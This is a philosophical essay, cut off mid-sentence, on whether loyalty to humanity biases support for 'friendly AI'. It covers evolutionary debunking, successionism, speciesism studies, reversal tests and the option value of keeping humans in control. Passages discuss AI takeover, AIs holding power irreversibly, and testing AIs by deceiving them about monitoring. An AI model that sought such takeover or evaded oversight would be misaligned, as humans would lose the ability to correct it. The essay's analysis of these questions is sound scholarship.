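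### Loyalty to humanity as an inheritance

Natural selection could explain why people in most times and places have thought that they should protect themselves, do more for their own children than for strangers, and return favours. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that a creature that saw an act's danger as a reason to do it would run off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own young. Neither would leave many descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help their offspring and those who have groomed them. Street thinks our values would be very different if we had evolved more like lions. Males might feel they should kill cubs that weren't theirs, and females might not blame them.

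Our ancestors would have passed on a preference for their own kind whether or not their own kind deserved it. The woman's confidence that humans matter more is therefore poor evidence that they do, and so is the agreement of billions of people. Derek Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation only cancels the support an attitude gets from being widespread, and leaves open whether the attitude is justified. Kahane thinks such an explanation weakens a belief more when intuition was its only support.

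However, the evolutionary explanation accounts for loyalty to family better than loyalty to our species. Selection favours concern for relatives and for people who reciprocate, and our ancestors' rivals were often other humans. Loyalty to eight billion strangers must owe a good deal to culture or reasoning, even if it draws on older feelings. Anyone who wants to debunk that loyalty also has to explain the part played by culture or reasoning.

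Debunking also applies only to beliefs that could be true or false independently of what people care about. Kahane notes that Bernard Williams had no reason to be moved by such arguments, because he denied that there are truths of this kind about value. Williams claimed that humans are important to us, and explaining how they became important to us doesn't contradict that. Nina Panickssery even offered such an explanation herself, describing her preference for her own kind as hardwired by biology. Debunking is instead a problem for someone who thinks that humans matter more as a matter of fact and that their feelings reveal this.

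### Whether impartiality escapes

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use evolution to defend universal benevolence, the impartial principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. They argue that evolution can explain why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would believe in universal benevolence, which doesn't help a creature reproduce. They attribute that belief to a general ability to reason, which helped our ancestors survive but also lets us grasp truths that are no use for survival.

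Roger Crisp (2025) recalls the exchange between Darwin and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that lies behind this argument. Darwin suggested that if we had evolved like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on common-sense rules, but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence. If Sidgwick is right, the argument undermines the belief that humans deserve extra weight, but not a critic's principle that humans and machines should be weighed impartially.

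Crisp doubts that benevolence is the only principle that survives evolutionary debunking. Evolution favours a mixture of concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it doesn't explain pure selfishness any better than pure impartiality. The usefulness of a belief also doesn't always count against it. Arithmetic was useful to our ancestors, and we are still justified in believing that 7 + 5 = 12. Asking what we would believe if the claim were false is a hard test to apply here, since nobody can say what we would have evolved to believe if 7 + 5 were 13. Defenders of partiality can claim that their principle is self-evident too, and Crisp suspects that most rational people would agree that we owe more to our own children. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking as well.

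Crisp still leans towards the impartial side. He imagines two planets of rational beings. On one, they throw away value for no reason. On the other, they readily sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to whose good it is. He finds the rationality of the first group more doubtful. Many people will agree, but they are relying on another intuition, one about selfishness rather than loyalty to a group.

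Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) raises a more serious problem. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Most people would start with the belief that pain is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If evolution discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and an impartial person is left with no good to weigh. If the belief about suffering survives because it also seems right on reflection, parents can defend their belief in duties to their children the same way.

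De Lazari-Radek and Singer foresaw part of this and replied that if every theory of wellbeing has a debunking explanation, no theory is worse off than its rivals. Kahane compares them to members of a cult who argue about what makes their leader great, and then discover they admire him only because someone brainwashed them all. In his view, the members shouldn't go back to the argument on the grounds that everyone's opinion is equally unreliable.

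Reasoning from a debunked belief doesn't restore its justification either. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor tells him that his backyard isn't special, so if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The visitor is more consistent, but counting grass is still pointless. Similarly, if our concern for relatives has no justification, extending it to every human, or to every being that can feel, doesn't provide one.

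A critic who tells someone "you value humans only because evolution made you" should therefore examine her own values too. If she wants to fill the universe with happy machines, she is relying on the belief that happiness is good, which has a similar history. Kahane guesses that if we removed every value that evolution had influenced, we would be left with something stranger than utilitarianism, perhaps a life of ascetic contemplation that took no account of pain.

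### If the argument applies to every value

Street thinks the argument does apply to all our values if moral realism is true. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truths he believes in. Street offers him two options and argues that both fail.

The realist can say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the truth about value. In that case, evolution pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat whose owner hopes to reach Bermuda, and our values could match the truth only by luck. The realist may answer that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street replies that we can test a value only against other values. If evolution distorted most of them, we are using distorted values to correct one another.

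Alternatively, the moral realist can say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street objects that moral feelings are better explained by their usefulness. Feeling that a favour calls for a favour in return links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex makes a hand jerk back from a hot stove. That usefulness is enough to explain why the feeling spread, so moral truths add nothing to the explanation.

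Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what we value, not that all our values are unjustified. On this view, evolution could have shaped our values without leading us away from any independent truth about what is valuable.

Moral realists have several replies. One comes from Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011). As Kahane explains the argument, if pain is bad, evolution gave us a true belief about it, even though selection favoured beliefs for helping us reproduce, not for being true. If pain isn't bad, we are badly mistaken about value, but we would be mistaken whatever the history of the belief. This can seem to assume the conclusion. Its defenders answer that nobody could show that eyesight is reliable without trusting something they had seen. But someone convinced that humans deserve special loyalty can reason the same way, so the reply doesn't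 help the critic argue against that belief.

Others question the biology. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary hypotheses of Street and Richard Joyce, another leading debunker. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculations, though she thinks their outline is secure. Kahane adds that values differ so much between cultures that evolution can't plausibly explain them all. He suggests we might lower our confidence in each belief in proportion to evolution's influence on it, and he expects the reductions to be large.

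The evolutionary argument therefore gives very little support to either side in the debate over friendly AI. It casts doubt on loyalty to humanity only if realism is true, and in that case it casts about as much doubt on the critic's belief that machine happiness is good as on the loyalist's belief that humans matter more. Someone could still try to show that one value owes less to evolution than another, but Kahane warns that authors' opinions about which values evolution can explain tend to match their existing views suspiciously well.

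### Explaining the people who welcome replacement

Kulveit's explanation relies on psychology and culture rather than genes. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. Kulveit thinks this conflict is painful, and that sadness at becoming obsolete and the wish to be on the winning side, among other feelings, make it worse. Ideas that relieve the pain will spread whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it well because it implies that the people building AI are heroes and that the future will be good. It can also draw on ideas that people already find persuasive, such as that prejudice is wrong or that parents should let their children grow up.

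If someone came to believe in successionism this way, the cause plainly doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, because a wish to feel heroic would make it attractive even if it were false. But Kulveit lacks evidence that this wish is the cause. He quotes successionists but doesn't report any study of how they came to their views. He also says that people more often relieve the same conflict by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI first. The conflict alone therefore can't explain why someone becomes a successionist instead.

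The theory predicts that successionism should be more common among people closer to AI development, because Kulveit says the conflict is stronger in them. Andrew Critch's estimate of how many AI professionals would accept human extinction doesn't test this, because it gives no figure for anyone else. Even if successionism is more common among people closer to AI development, there could be other explanations. People at AI companies may know something that outsiders don't, or people horrified by successionism may refuse to work there.

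Kahane describes a similar problem in philosophy. Most philosophers reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, because they wouldn't plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked. Tim Mulgan observed that many undergraduates find this objection unconvincing, and that few of those students become philosophers, so the consensus may partly reflect who stayed in the field. Researchers could test whether recruitment has a similar effect in AI by surveying people before they join a company and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, many should become more sympathetic to successionism after they start building AI, whereas if recruitment explains the difference, they should have been more sympathetic before they joined.

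One of Kulveit's readers complained that he had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write nearly the same essay about AI safety. That essay would be easy to write, because people who believe that machines will kill everyone unless a few people stop them can see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas about doom, and had notes on the subject. His own essay explicitly sets aside whether successionism is true, though he says he thinks it false and dangerous and puts some arguments against it in an appendix. Readers who skip the appendix may think he has refuted successionism when he has only offered a possible reason for its appeal.

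### Explaining the critics of friendly AI

Wei Dai applied the same kind of explanation to himself in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012). The critics doubted the plan of Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute to form a team to build friendly AI (FAI), but they weren't successionists. Some wanted to work on computer security or better laws instead, and others wanted to make humans more intelligent or copy human minds onto computers. Dai thought ideal reasoners wouldn't disagree like this, so he concluded that most of the critics were probably less than rational.

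Dai favoured raising human intelligence or copying minds, but he had noticed that he tended to be excited by technologies he knew little about and to become gloomier as he learned the details. The cypherpunk movement, for example, hoped to use cryptography to protect people's freedom, and Dai lost faith in its ideas after inventing some of the key pieces himself.

This is a good debunking argument, because ignorance could make a technology look promising whether or not it was. Dai also had some evidence for this cause, since he had seen his own views change, although that evidence is only his memory of his own opinions. He had no such evidence about the other critics. He declined to explain their views, to avoid offending them, and left readers to think of explanations. He trusted the reasoning on Yudkowsky's side little more.

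A reader objected that critics can disagree about the best plan and still be right to reject a bad one. Suppose there are 10,000 possible research topics and only one is right. Three critics each list ten topics, the right one and nine wrong ones chosen at random. The lists contain at most 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 different topics, so a wrong topic has less than a 0.3% chance of being on any of them. But if each critic then picks a favourite at random from his own list, the chance that all three pick the right topic is 1 in 1,000, so they would almost never agree on what to do.

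Dai answered that he hadn't meant to defend the institute. He feared that everyone's opinions, including his own, were too unreliable to be useful, and that averaging them wouldn't help if people shared the same biases. His doubts are about how to reach a good future, so someone could share them all without thinking that wanting friendly AI is a bias.

### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have better evidence about causes than either essay offers. In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) ran five studies of speciesism with members of the public online and with students. They developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism and found that it varied widely between people but was a stable trait. People who scored high also tended to show other forms of prejudice. The scores helped predict how much money and time people gave to animals and what food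 they chose, even after the researchers allowed for related traits.

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked whether people favour humans for their mental abilities or merely because they are human. In six studies with 2,217 participants, most people gave humans priority. The most important finding for the debate about bias is that people valued members of some species less even when the researchers accounted for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. Someone who says he puts humans first because they are cleverer may be sincere, but his reason probably doesn't explain all of his preference.

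These results support the first premise of a debunking argument, that species membership itself influences people's judgements, but not the second. Someone who thinks that species matters morally would expect it to influence careful people too, as promises do. The link with other prejudices doesn't settle whether species matters morally either. If devoted parents were more suspicious of foreigners, that wouldn't make it wrong to love one's children. A post on the Uehiro Centre's blog about the research says that what to make of the findings is "a separate, moral question", though it suggests that people who condemn racism might reconsider speciesism.

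If loyalty to the species were a powerful instinct, people should find human extinction especially terrible. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people across samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought human extinction should be prevented, but they didn't think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but from which it recovered. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal rather than our own.

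This finding is the opposite of what a simple attachment to *Homo sapiens* would predict. People may think of an animal species as something to preserve, but of humanity as many individuals who would die. This makes it harder to dismiss the wish for a human future as a crude instinct for species survival. The finding also counts against the claim that common sense supports Nick Bostrom's view that losing the whole future is far worse than a setback. But it doesn't refute Bostrom, since many participants may never have thought about how long the future could be.

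We can only guess how this applies to digital minds. People might care more about a machine than about a pig because the machine can talk, or less because it has no body they recognise. A researcher could test whether the material matters to people by describing two minds with the same abilities and feelings, one made of cells and the other of silicon, and asking which to save. If people chose the one made of cells, the material would be influencing their judgement. Moral argument would still be needed to decide whether it should.

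## How an agent can test its own motives

A woman who wants friendly AI can use six tests to question herself about whether species influences her judgement. Surveys can show that it influences many people's judgements, but not whether it influences hers. In most of the tests, she changes something that shouldn't matter if her stated reason is her real one, then checks whether her answer changes.

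Suppose a researcher named Nadia works at a charity that campaigns for slower AI development. She says she wants friendly AI because a future run by unaligned AIs would probably contain much less value. She also says she doesn't mind what kind of being enjoys that value.

### Substitution

Nadia writes out her argument that AIs won't share human values, so a future under their control would be worse. She then replaces "human" with the name of a smaller group, such as "North American", which Matthew Barnett suggested. The argument becomes that people from other continents won't share North American values, so a future under their control would be worse. She would be ashamed to say this aloud. The test detects arguments that persuade people only because those people belong to the favoured group. Barnett likens concern for the human species as such to the attitude of a nationalist who cares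 more about his nation's survival than about the people who live in it.

The result can mislead, because the new wording changes the facts as well as the group. People on other continents mostly love their children, enjoy music and hate pain, so they share most of what North Americans care about. To keep the facts the same, Nadia must imagine that everyone on the other continents wants only paperclips. She would then fear their rule wherever she came from. The argument persuades her again, but because love and music would be lost, not because North America is special.

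Barnett also coined the word "shumanity" for the humans alive today. If Nadia's argument is about the values of shumanity, new generations may drop many of them anyway. She therefore has to predict that AIs would depart further from those values than our descendants would, a step she had skipped by using the phrase "human values". She rewrites her argument to say that AIs outside their makers' control may not care about friendship, curiosity or anyone's happiness, and that a future without these would be poor. She is less sure of this version, but she isn't embarrassed by it.

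### Separation

Nadia doesn't mention humans in her new argument, but she may still be thinking of them. To find out, she ranks four futures that vary who rules independently of what the rulers value. She assumes that the rulers are equally conscious in all four, and that nobody suffered or died to bring any of them about.

| Future | Rulers | Their values | Rank if species matters most | Rank if values matter most |
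|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | humans | ones she endorses | 1 | 1 |
| B | AIs | ones she endorses | 3 | 2 |
| C | humans | ones she rejects | 2 | 3 |
| D | AIs | ones she rejects | 4 | 4 |

The choice between B and C is the most informative. Suppose good values add *v* to a future and human rulers add *s*. Then A is worth *v* + *s*, B is worth *v*, C is worth *s* and D is worth 0, so she prefers B to C if *v* is larger than *s*.

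Nadia ranks the futures A, B, C, D. She would rather have decent AIs than human tyrants. But she also prefers A to B, which differ only in who rules, so her *s* isn't zero. To estimate *s*, she imagines A getting gradually worse, with less music and less freedom, until she would be equally happy with B. That happens when A has lost about a tenth of its value.

This test can mislead her if she fills in details without noticing. AIs with values she endorses would presumably be kind to people, so she may like B because she pictures humans living well in it. To learn whether she would mind humans disappearing, she needs to imagine a version of B in which the last humans died peacefully long ago.

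In real decisions, nobody will label the rulers' values for her, and a preference for humans may then be a bet about values. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's essay on takeovers expected AIs to have better values than the average human, but was much less sure what AIs' values would be. This uncertainty matters because anyone who seizes the world probably has much worse values than is typical of their kind. Suppose AIs' values score 60 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30, while humans' score 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst tenth of each group average 1.755 standard deviations below the mean:

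AIs: 60 − 1.755 × 30 ≈ 7

Humans: 50 − 1.755 × 10 ≈ 32

If usurpers come from the worst tenth, then on these invented figures even someone with no loyalty to humans should prefer a human usurper, although the average AI is better than the average human.

### The reversal test and the double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose two ways to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Part of their evidence is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose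 to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe way to make people more intelligent. Many people think the overall consequences would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to make everyone less intelligent, and expect nearly all of them to say no. Anyone who gives both answers must think that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a scale are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we were at one. People who believe we are should explain why, and if they can't, they have reason to suspect themselves of bias.

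Bostrom and Ord allow that there can be good reasons to prefer the status quo. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed worse sizes. The United States may be wise to keep its old units if switching to the metric system would cost too much. A change may also be too risky, or someone may think that we should benefit the people who will exist anyway and have no duty to create better-off people instead.

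Nadia applies the test to the share of important public decisions that AIs make. She thinks a larger share would be bad, but she doesn't want a smaller one either, because she likes the software that sends ambulances to the right place. She therefore has to explain why today's share should be the best. Her answer is that once AIs make nearly all the decisions, people may be unable to take them back. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, but they point out that unforeseen consequences can also be good. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or music. Nadia's answer is a good reason not to let AIs decide almost everything. But she also opposes letting them make a few more decisions that people could easily reverse, and because she can't explain why,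 she suspects that this objection comes from status quo bias.

The test is less useful for judging an AI takeover, which is about as large a change as anyone could propose. Bostrom and Ord designed it for things that vary along a scale, and they say its results are less definite for large changes, because a long stretch of a scale is more likely than a short one to contain the best point.

The double reversal test uses a story in which poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident. Should they add more poison to prevent this? If that would be absurd, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong case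 that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

In a similar story about AI, a pollutant might make people slightly crueller to strangers. The government appoints AI advisers who care more about strangers than people do, just enough to keep its decisions as kind as before. When the pollution clears, its decisions will be kinder than ever. Nadia doesn't think people should dismiss the advisers to restore the old level of cruelty. She therefore has a reason to welcome such advisers today, even though their values differ from ours. But in the story people know that the advisers are kind, have watched them for years and can dismiss them at any time. Nobody could dismiss AIs that had taken over, so the story gives her no reason to welcome a takeover.

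Someone can also fail the reversal test without being irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, treats failure as evidence of irrational bias but not proof. He uses G. A. Cohen's conservatism about valuable things to defend some preferences for the status quo. One of his examples is the biblical Job, whose children die in a trial of his faith and who later receives ten more. Job has reason to regret the exchange, however good the new children are. A person who feels the same about replacing humanity may have a reason that a crude use of the reversal test would dismiss as bias. Nebel considers this defense only partial, since other reasons may outweigh the reason to keep what exists.

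He also suggests asking whether someone would still prefer an outcome if she learned that it wasn't the status quo. Nadia imagines discovering that decent AIs have secretly run the world for centuries. She would be furious about the secrecy, but she wouldn't want a revolution to put humans in charge. Her preference for human rule therefore seems to be partly a preference for whoever already rules.

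Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they miss one way of providing the explanation it requires. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends status quo bias, suggesting that such inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. Even if they do, that value may not extend to deciding how much to entrust to a machine, since our ancestors never faced that decision.

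### Changed position

Nadia can also use a test suggested by Christiano's golden rule. She imagines that another civilisation created her and asks what policy she would want it to follow. This detects rules she accepts only while she is on the stronger side. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky began to doubt his early plans when he considered how they would look to people who didn't want to die.

Nadia thinks developers should test AIs by deceiving them about whether anyone is watching. If she were the AI, she would hate this. She would want her makers to hear her objections and not to erase her for having the wrong opinions. But she would have no complaint if they had waited to create her until they knew how to treat her well, since she wouldn't have existed during the wait. So when she imagines being the AI, she can still support delay, but not all the methods she recommends to developers.

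Imagining what you would want in someone else's position doesn't always show what that person should get. A judge who imagines being a burglar would want to go free, but shouldn't release the burglar for that reason. Similarly, if Nadia's makers had given her a desire to rule, she would want them to step aside. It is fairer for her to choose a policy without knowing whether she will be a maker, a creation or one of the makers' grandchildren, whose interests are also at stake. One of Barnett's opponents argued that people now alive have obligations to future generations and no right to trade away those generations' influence to AIs.

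When Nadia imagines being an AI, she also can't help imagining it with a mind like her own. She hates being deceived, but a real AI might not care about that and might suffer from something that has never troubled a human.

### Incentives

Nadia next asks whether she would still hold her view if her job, friends or status changed. A charity pays her to work on the dangers of AI, her closest friends agree with her, and journalists call her for comment. She imagines losing all this and joining an AI company with better pay and pleasant colleagues. The test is meant to detect motives such as the wish to feel heroic, which Jan Kulveit suspects in successionists.

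Age can be an incentive too. In the debate over Barnett's essay, a man in his mid-twenties said that slowing AI down was a great deal for him because he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next twenty years, and that he would be much more opposed to a delay if he expected to die of old age within five. Barnett replied that a typical American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, and asked whether the man had any elderly relatives he cared about. Nadia is thirty and her father is eighty. When she imagines telling him why a cure for his illness should wait, she finds it harder to argue for delay, although none of her premises has changed.

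Nadia's answer can mislead her, because it is only a guess about how she would behave. Old records are better evidence. She finds an email from before she joined the charity, telling a friend that a future run by unaligned AIs had a 60% chance of being much worse than a human one. She now says 80%, but can't name an argument that persuaded her to raise the figure. She may have learned a good deal from her colleagues or just picked up their confidence.

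### Advance commitment

Finally, Nadia writes down which findings about AI minds would change her support for friendly AI, and by how much. A dated note makes it harder for her to change her standards once the findings arrive, which people can easily do without meaning to. One of Barnett's opponents admitted during their exchange that he was afraid he was moving the goalposts, because he disagreed with Barnett on so many points that he couldn't tell which ones his view depended on.

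Nadia considers what she would think if researchers established that unaligned AIs can feel pleasure and pain. She gives this an even chance, and expects that it would lower her confidence that their future would be much worse from 80% to 70%. If they established the opposite, her confidence would have to rise to a level *x* that makes the average equal to her present confidence:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × *x* = 80%, so *x* = 90%

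Suppose she had written that discovering that AIs have feelings would leave her confidence at 80%, and discovering that they feel nothing would raise it to 90%. The average would be 85%, so she would be expecting the research to support her side before anyone had done it. She should either raise her confidence now or admit that evidence of feeling would lower it.

She then tries to write down what would make her accept rule by AIs. When she ranked the four futures, she was willing to give up about a tenth of the future's value to have human rulers, so she should accept AI rulers if they would make the future a fifth better. But when she writes a statement saying she would, she can't bring herself to sign it.

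Someone who wants a human future for its own sake can truthfully say that no discovery about AIs would change their mind, so refusing to name one isn't necessarily dogmatic. A commitment to change one's mind can be too vague to be useful. Researchers may never agree on whether AIs feel anything, so Nadia should also say what evidence she would accept. She can't list discoveries that nobody has imagined yet, so it wouldn't be cheating to change her mind later for a reason that isn't on her list.

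### What Nadia may conclude

Nadia's willingness to give up a tenth of the future's value suggests a mild attachment to human rule, but her refusal to sign suggests a strong one. She needs an explanation that fits both answers. Counting the tests she passed wouldn't provide one, because the tests detect different faults.

She may not trust the evidence. In the ranking she took the AIs' good values as given, but to sign the note she would have to rely on somebody's study of them. She can check this by supposing the study could not be wrong. When she does, she still hesitates, though less than before. She seems both to distrust the evidence and to care more about human rule than she had admitted.

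Nadia may conclude that she wants the future to have a lot of value in it and also wants humans to run it. Her wish for human rule conflicts with her claim not to mind who runs the future, though the wish isn't a mistake in itself. She can drop the claim and defend her loyalty to humans openly, or keep the claim and try to give that loyalty no weight when she judges policies. She may also conclude that she should be less confident in her 80%, although nothing suggests that 60% was right. She has also found that she recommends some methods of testing AIs that she would object to if she were the AI.

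She can't conclude that her fears about AI are unfounded, because her father's age and her friends' opinions affect how she thinks about unaligned AIs, not what such AIs would do.

### The same tests on a successionist

Victor, who is also imaginary, works at an AI company. He thinks AIs should replace humanity because they will be more intelligent and have richer experiences. For the substitution test, he replaces "AIs" with "professors" and "humanity" with "everyone else in the village". He doesn't think greater intelligence is a reason for professors to replace everyone else in the village, so he drops that reason and keeps the one about experience.

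He ranks the four futures B, A, D, C. Like Nadia, he cares more about the rulers' values than about what the rulers are. But when the values are the same, he prefers machines, even though he assumes the humans are just as conscious. If he calls Nadia's preference for humans speciesism, he should call his preference for machines speciesism too.

The ordinary reversal test doesn't suit Victor well, because it catches people who oppose change in both directions and he is eager for change in one. Bostrom and Ord mention that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias towards the new. To check himself for this bias, Victor can imagine that contented AIs have run the world for a million years and that slightly happier minds could now replace them. If he would protect the AIs, he has to explain why he wouldn't protect humans. If he would replace them, and then replace their successors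 too, he is consistent, but he can't promise any civilisation a long future.

Victor also complains that alignment gives people too much control over the minds that come after them. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar complaint about parents choosing their children's genes, and ask whether parents should then have less influence than they have now. They think the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes such choices, may pass the test because he seems to want parents to have less influence. Victor doesn't pass as easily, because he spent a year choosing a school for his daughters and would be horrified if anyone told him to leave their values to chance. He needs to explain why influence that is good for his daughters would be bad for machines.

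Victor would want humans to step aside if he were an AI, but not if he were an old man who had never agreed to it. Since he doesn't know which he will be, he decides to support replacement only if humans consent to it, which is much less than he used to demand. He also owns shares in his company. When he imagines the company giving his job to an AI, he isn't sure he would still find the future so inspiring.

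He does better than Nadia at committing in advance. He writes and signs a statement that his support for replacement would fall to zero if AIs turned out to feel nothing. But he has also written that he would accept an AI's own report of what it feels, which is weak evidence because the AI has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings.

### Consistent bigots and unreliable witnesses

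The tests can show that someone's views are inconsistent, but not that they are false. A man who thinks that only humans matter could pass all six. He ranks the futures A, C, B, D and says openly that he cares more about species than about values. He agrees that Martians should put Martians first. No job or friendship depends on his opinion, and he writes down that no discovery about AI minds would change it. If he applies the same principle to his nationality, he can even accept Barnett's sentence about North American values. A consistent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would pass too. Someone else might fail all six tests and still be right about what unaligned AIs would do.

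Most of the evidence also comes from people's reports about themselves, which can be wrong. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) investigated people's tendency to think others are more biased than themselves. If a man rates other people's proneness to a bias at 5 and his own at 3, his blind spot is 2. In two studies, the researchers found blind spots for many classic biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They also measured participants' cognitive sophistication, including how open-minded their thinking was, and found that more sophisticated participants tended to have larger blind spots.

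The New Yorker reported this as showing that clever people are more prone to bias. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects the magazine, noting that West and colleagues twice say people with greater cognitive ability are less prone to most biases. But the clever participants were no better than others at noticing their own biases. Nadia's education may therefore help her avoid some errors, but it doesn't qualify her to declare herself free of them.

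Admitting to a bias doesn't seem to help much either. The size of participants' blind spots was generally unrelated to how biased they were on the researchers' problems, so people who saw themselves as no better than others didn't reliably do better. Wei Dai was honest in admitting, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, that he couldn't trust his own views, but that isn't evidence that they were sounder than anyone else's. However, the studies were about errors such as anchoring, and loyalty to one's species may work differently.

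It is also unclear how far a test such as Bostrom and Ord's reduces bias. They infer that if someone's considered judgement changes after the test, the earlier judgement was biased. But people may also change their answer because they can't explain it on the spot. Bostrom and Ord don't report an experiment in which people judged better after taking the test.

Researchers could test for status quo bias without relying on introspection. They could describe the same two well-run civilisations to everyone, one governed by humans and the other by AIs, but tell half the participants that the humans are already in charge and the other half that the AIs are. If each half preferred the existing rulers, as the Californians preferred their existing electricity supply, the difference between the halves would measure the bias. The researchers could also give some people in each half the reversal test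 before they chose, and see whether the difference was smaller among them.

People recognise bias more easily in others than in themselves, so Nadia and Victor might learn more by questioning each other. She would probably have asked about his shares before he thought of them, and he would have asked about her father. Both would enjoy catching the other out, which might make them thorough.

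## Acting while the motive remains in doubt

Nadia, the researcher who found some loyalty to humans behind her concern for the future, still has to decide whether to go to work tomorrow. She can't tell how much of her support for friendly AI comes from that loyalty. But she can ask what someone without that loyalty would do if he knew as little about future AIs as she does. Many people think he would keep humans in control for now, because he could change his mind later.

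### Keeping the choice open

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Humans who keep control of the future can still hand it to AIs next century if that turns out to be a good idea. If they hand it over today and regret it, they may be unable to take it back, because the AIs will hold the power. *Option Value, an Introductory Guide* traces one version of the idea to work that economists published in 1974, and distinguishes it from an older kind that matters only to people who dislike risk. In the 1974 version, even someone who doesn't mind risk gains by waiting if she may learn something that would change her decision.

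Suppose a human-guided future is worth 1. An AI-run future is worth either 2 or 0, with equal chance, and nobody knows which. Handing over control now is worth:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Keeping control for ever is also worth 1, so there seems to be nothing to choose between them. But if people wait, learn the truth and hand over control only if the AI-run future is worth 2, they can expect:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

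They must subtract whatever the delay costs.

This assumes that people would act on good news about AIs. Nadia couldn't bring herself to sign a statement that she would, and many people may be like her. If humans would act on the good news only with probability *q*, waiting is worth:

0.5 × (2*q* + 1 − *q*) + 0.5 × 1 = 1 + 0.5*q*

If *q* is 0.2, waiting is worth 1.1, so a delay that loses more than 0.1 makes waiting worse than handing over at once. If *q* is 0, the option to hand over later is worthless because nobody will ever use it. The argument therefore weakens as people's bias towards humans grows, even though the most biased people have the strongest motive to make the argument. Someone who has privately decided never to hand over control can't honestly give option value as her reason for waiting.

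People might also make the opposite mistake and hand over control when the AI-run future is worth 0, persuaded by charming machines or companies with something to sell. If they would do this with probability *e* after bad news, waiting is worth 1 + 0.5(*q* − *e*). If *e* equals *q*, people are as likely to hand over control after bad news as after good, and they gain nothing by waiting.

Option value matters most when the two futures look about equally good, as they do here (the ratio *r* is 1). If the better AI-run future were worth only 1.2, handing over control now would be worth 0.6, and an impartial person would keep humans in control even if *q* were 0.

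### Whether humans would use the option

The people who should give up control may be the least willing to do so. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this objection to a similar argument, that we should keep civilisation going because our descendants can always end it if the future turns out badly. In a terrible future, people probably couldn't or wouldn't end civilisation, because if they were able to think carefully and act together, the future probably wouldn't be so terrible.

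The same problem affects a handover to AIs. Suppose the human-guided future is equally likely to be worth 1.5, under a free and thoughtful society, or 0.5, under a dictator. The average is still 1. If either would act on good news about AIs half the time, the option adds 0.25 to the value of the future. But suppose the free society would always act on it and the dictator never would. People would still hand over control half the time, but the option would add only:

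0.5 × 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.125

The option loses half its value because the society that would use it has the least to gain.

Humans could also lose the option without losing power. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, warns that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected together, the distances could make it very hard to act on a common decision. *Unpicking Extinction* favours delaying human extinction because it is irreversible, but doubts how much option value adds to the case. Waiting also has dangers, and the paper notes that people may eventually have to gamble on advanced AI to escape other disasters.

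A reflective AI might keep options open as well. Suppose humans hand over control now, and AIs that discovered their future was worth 0 would return it with probability *b*. Handing over is then worth:

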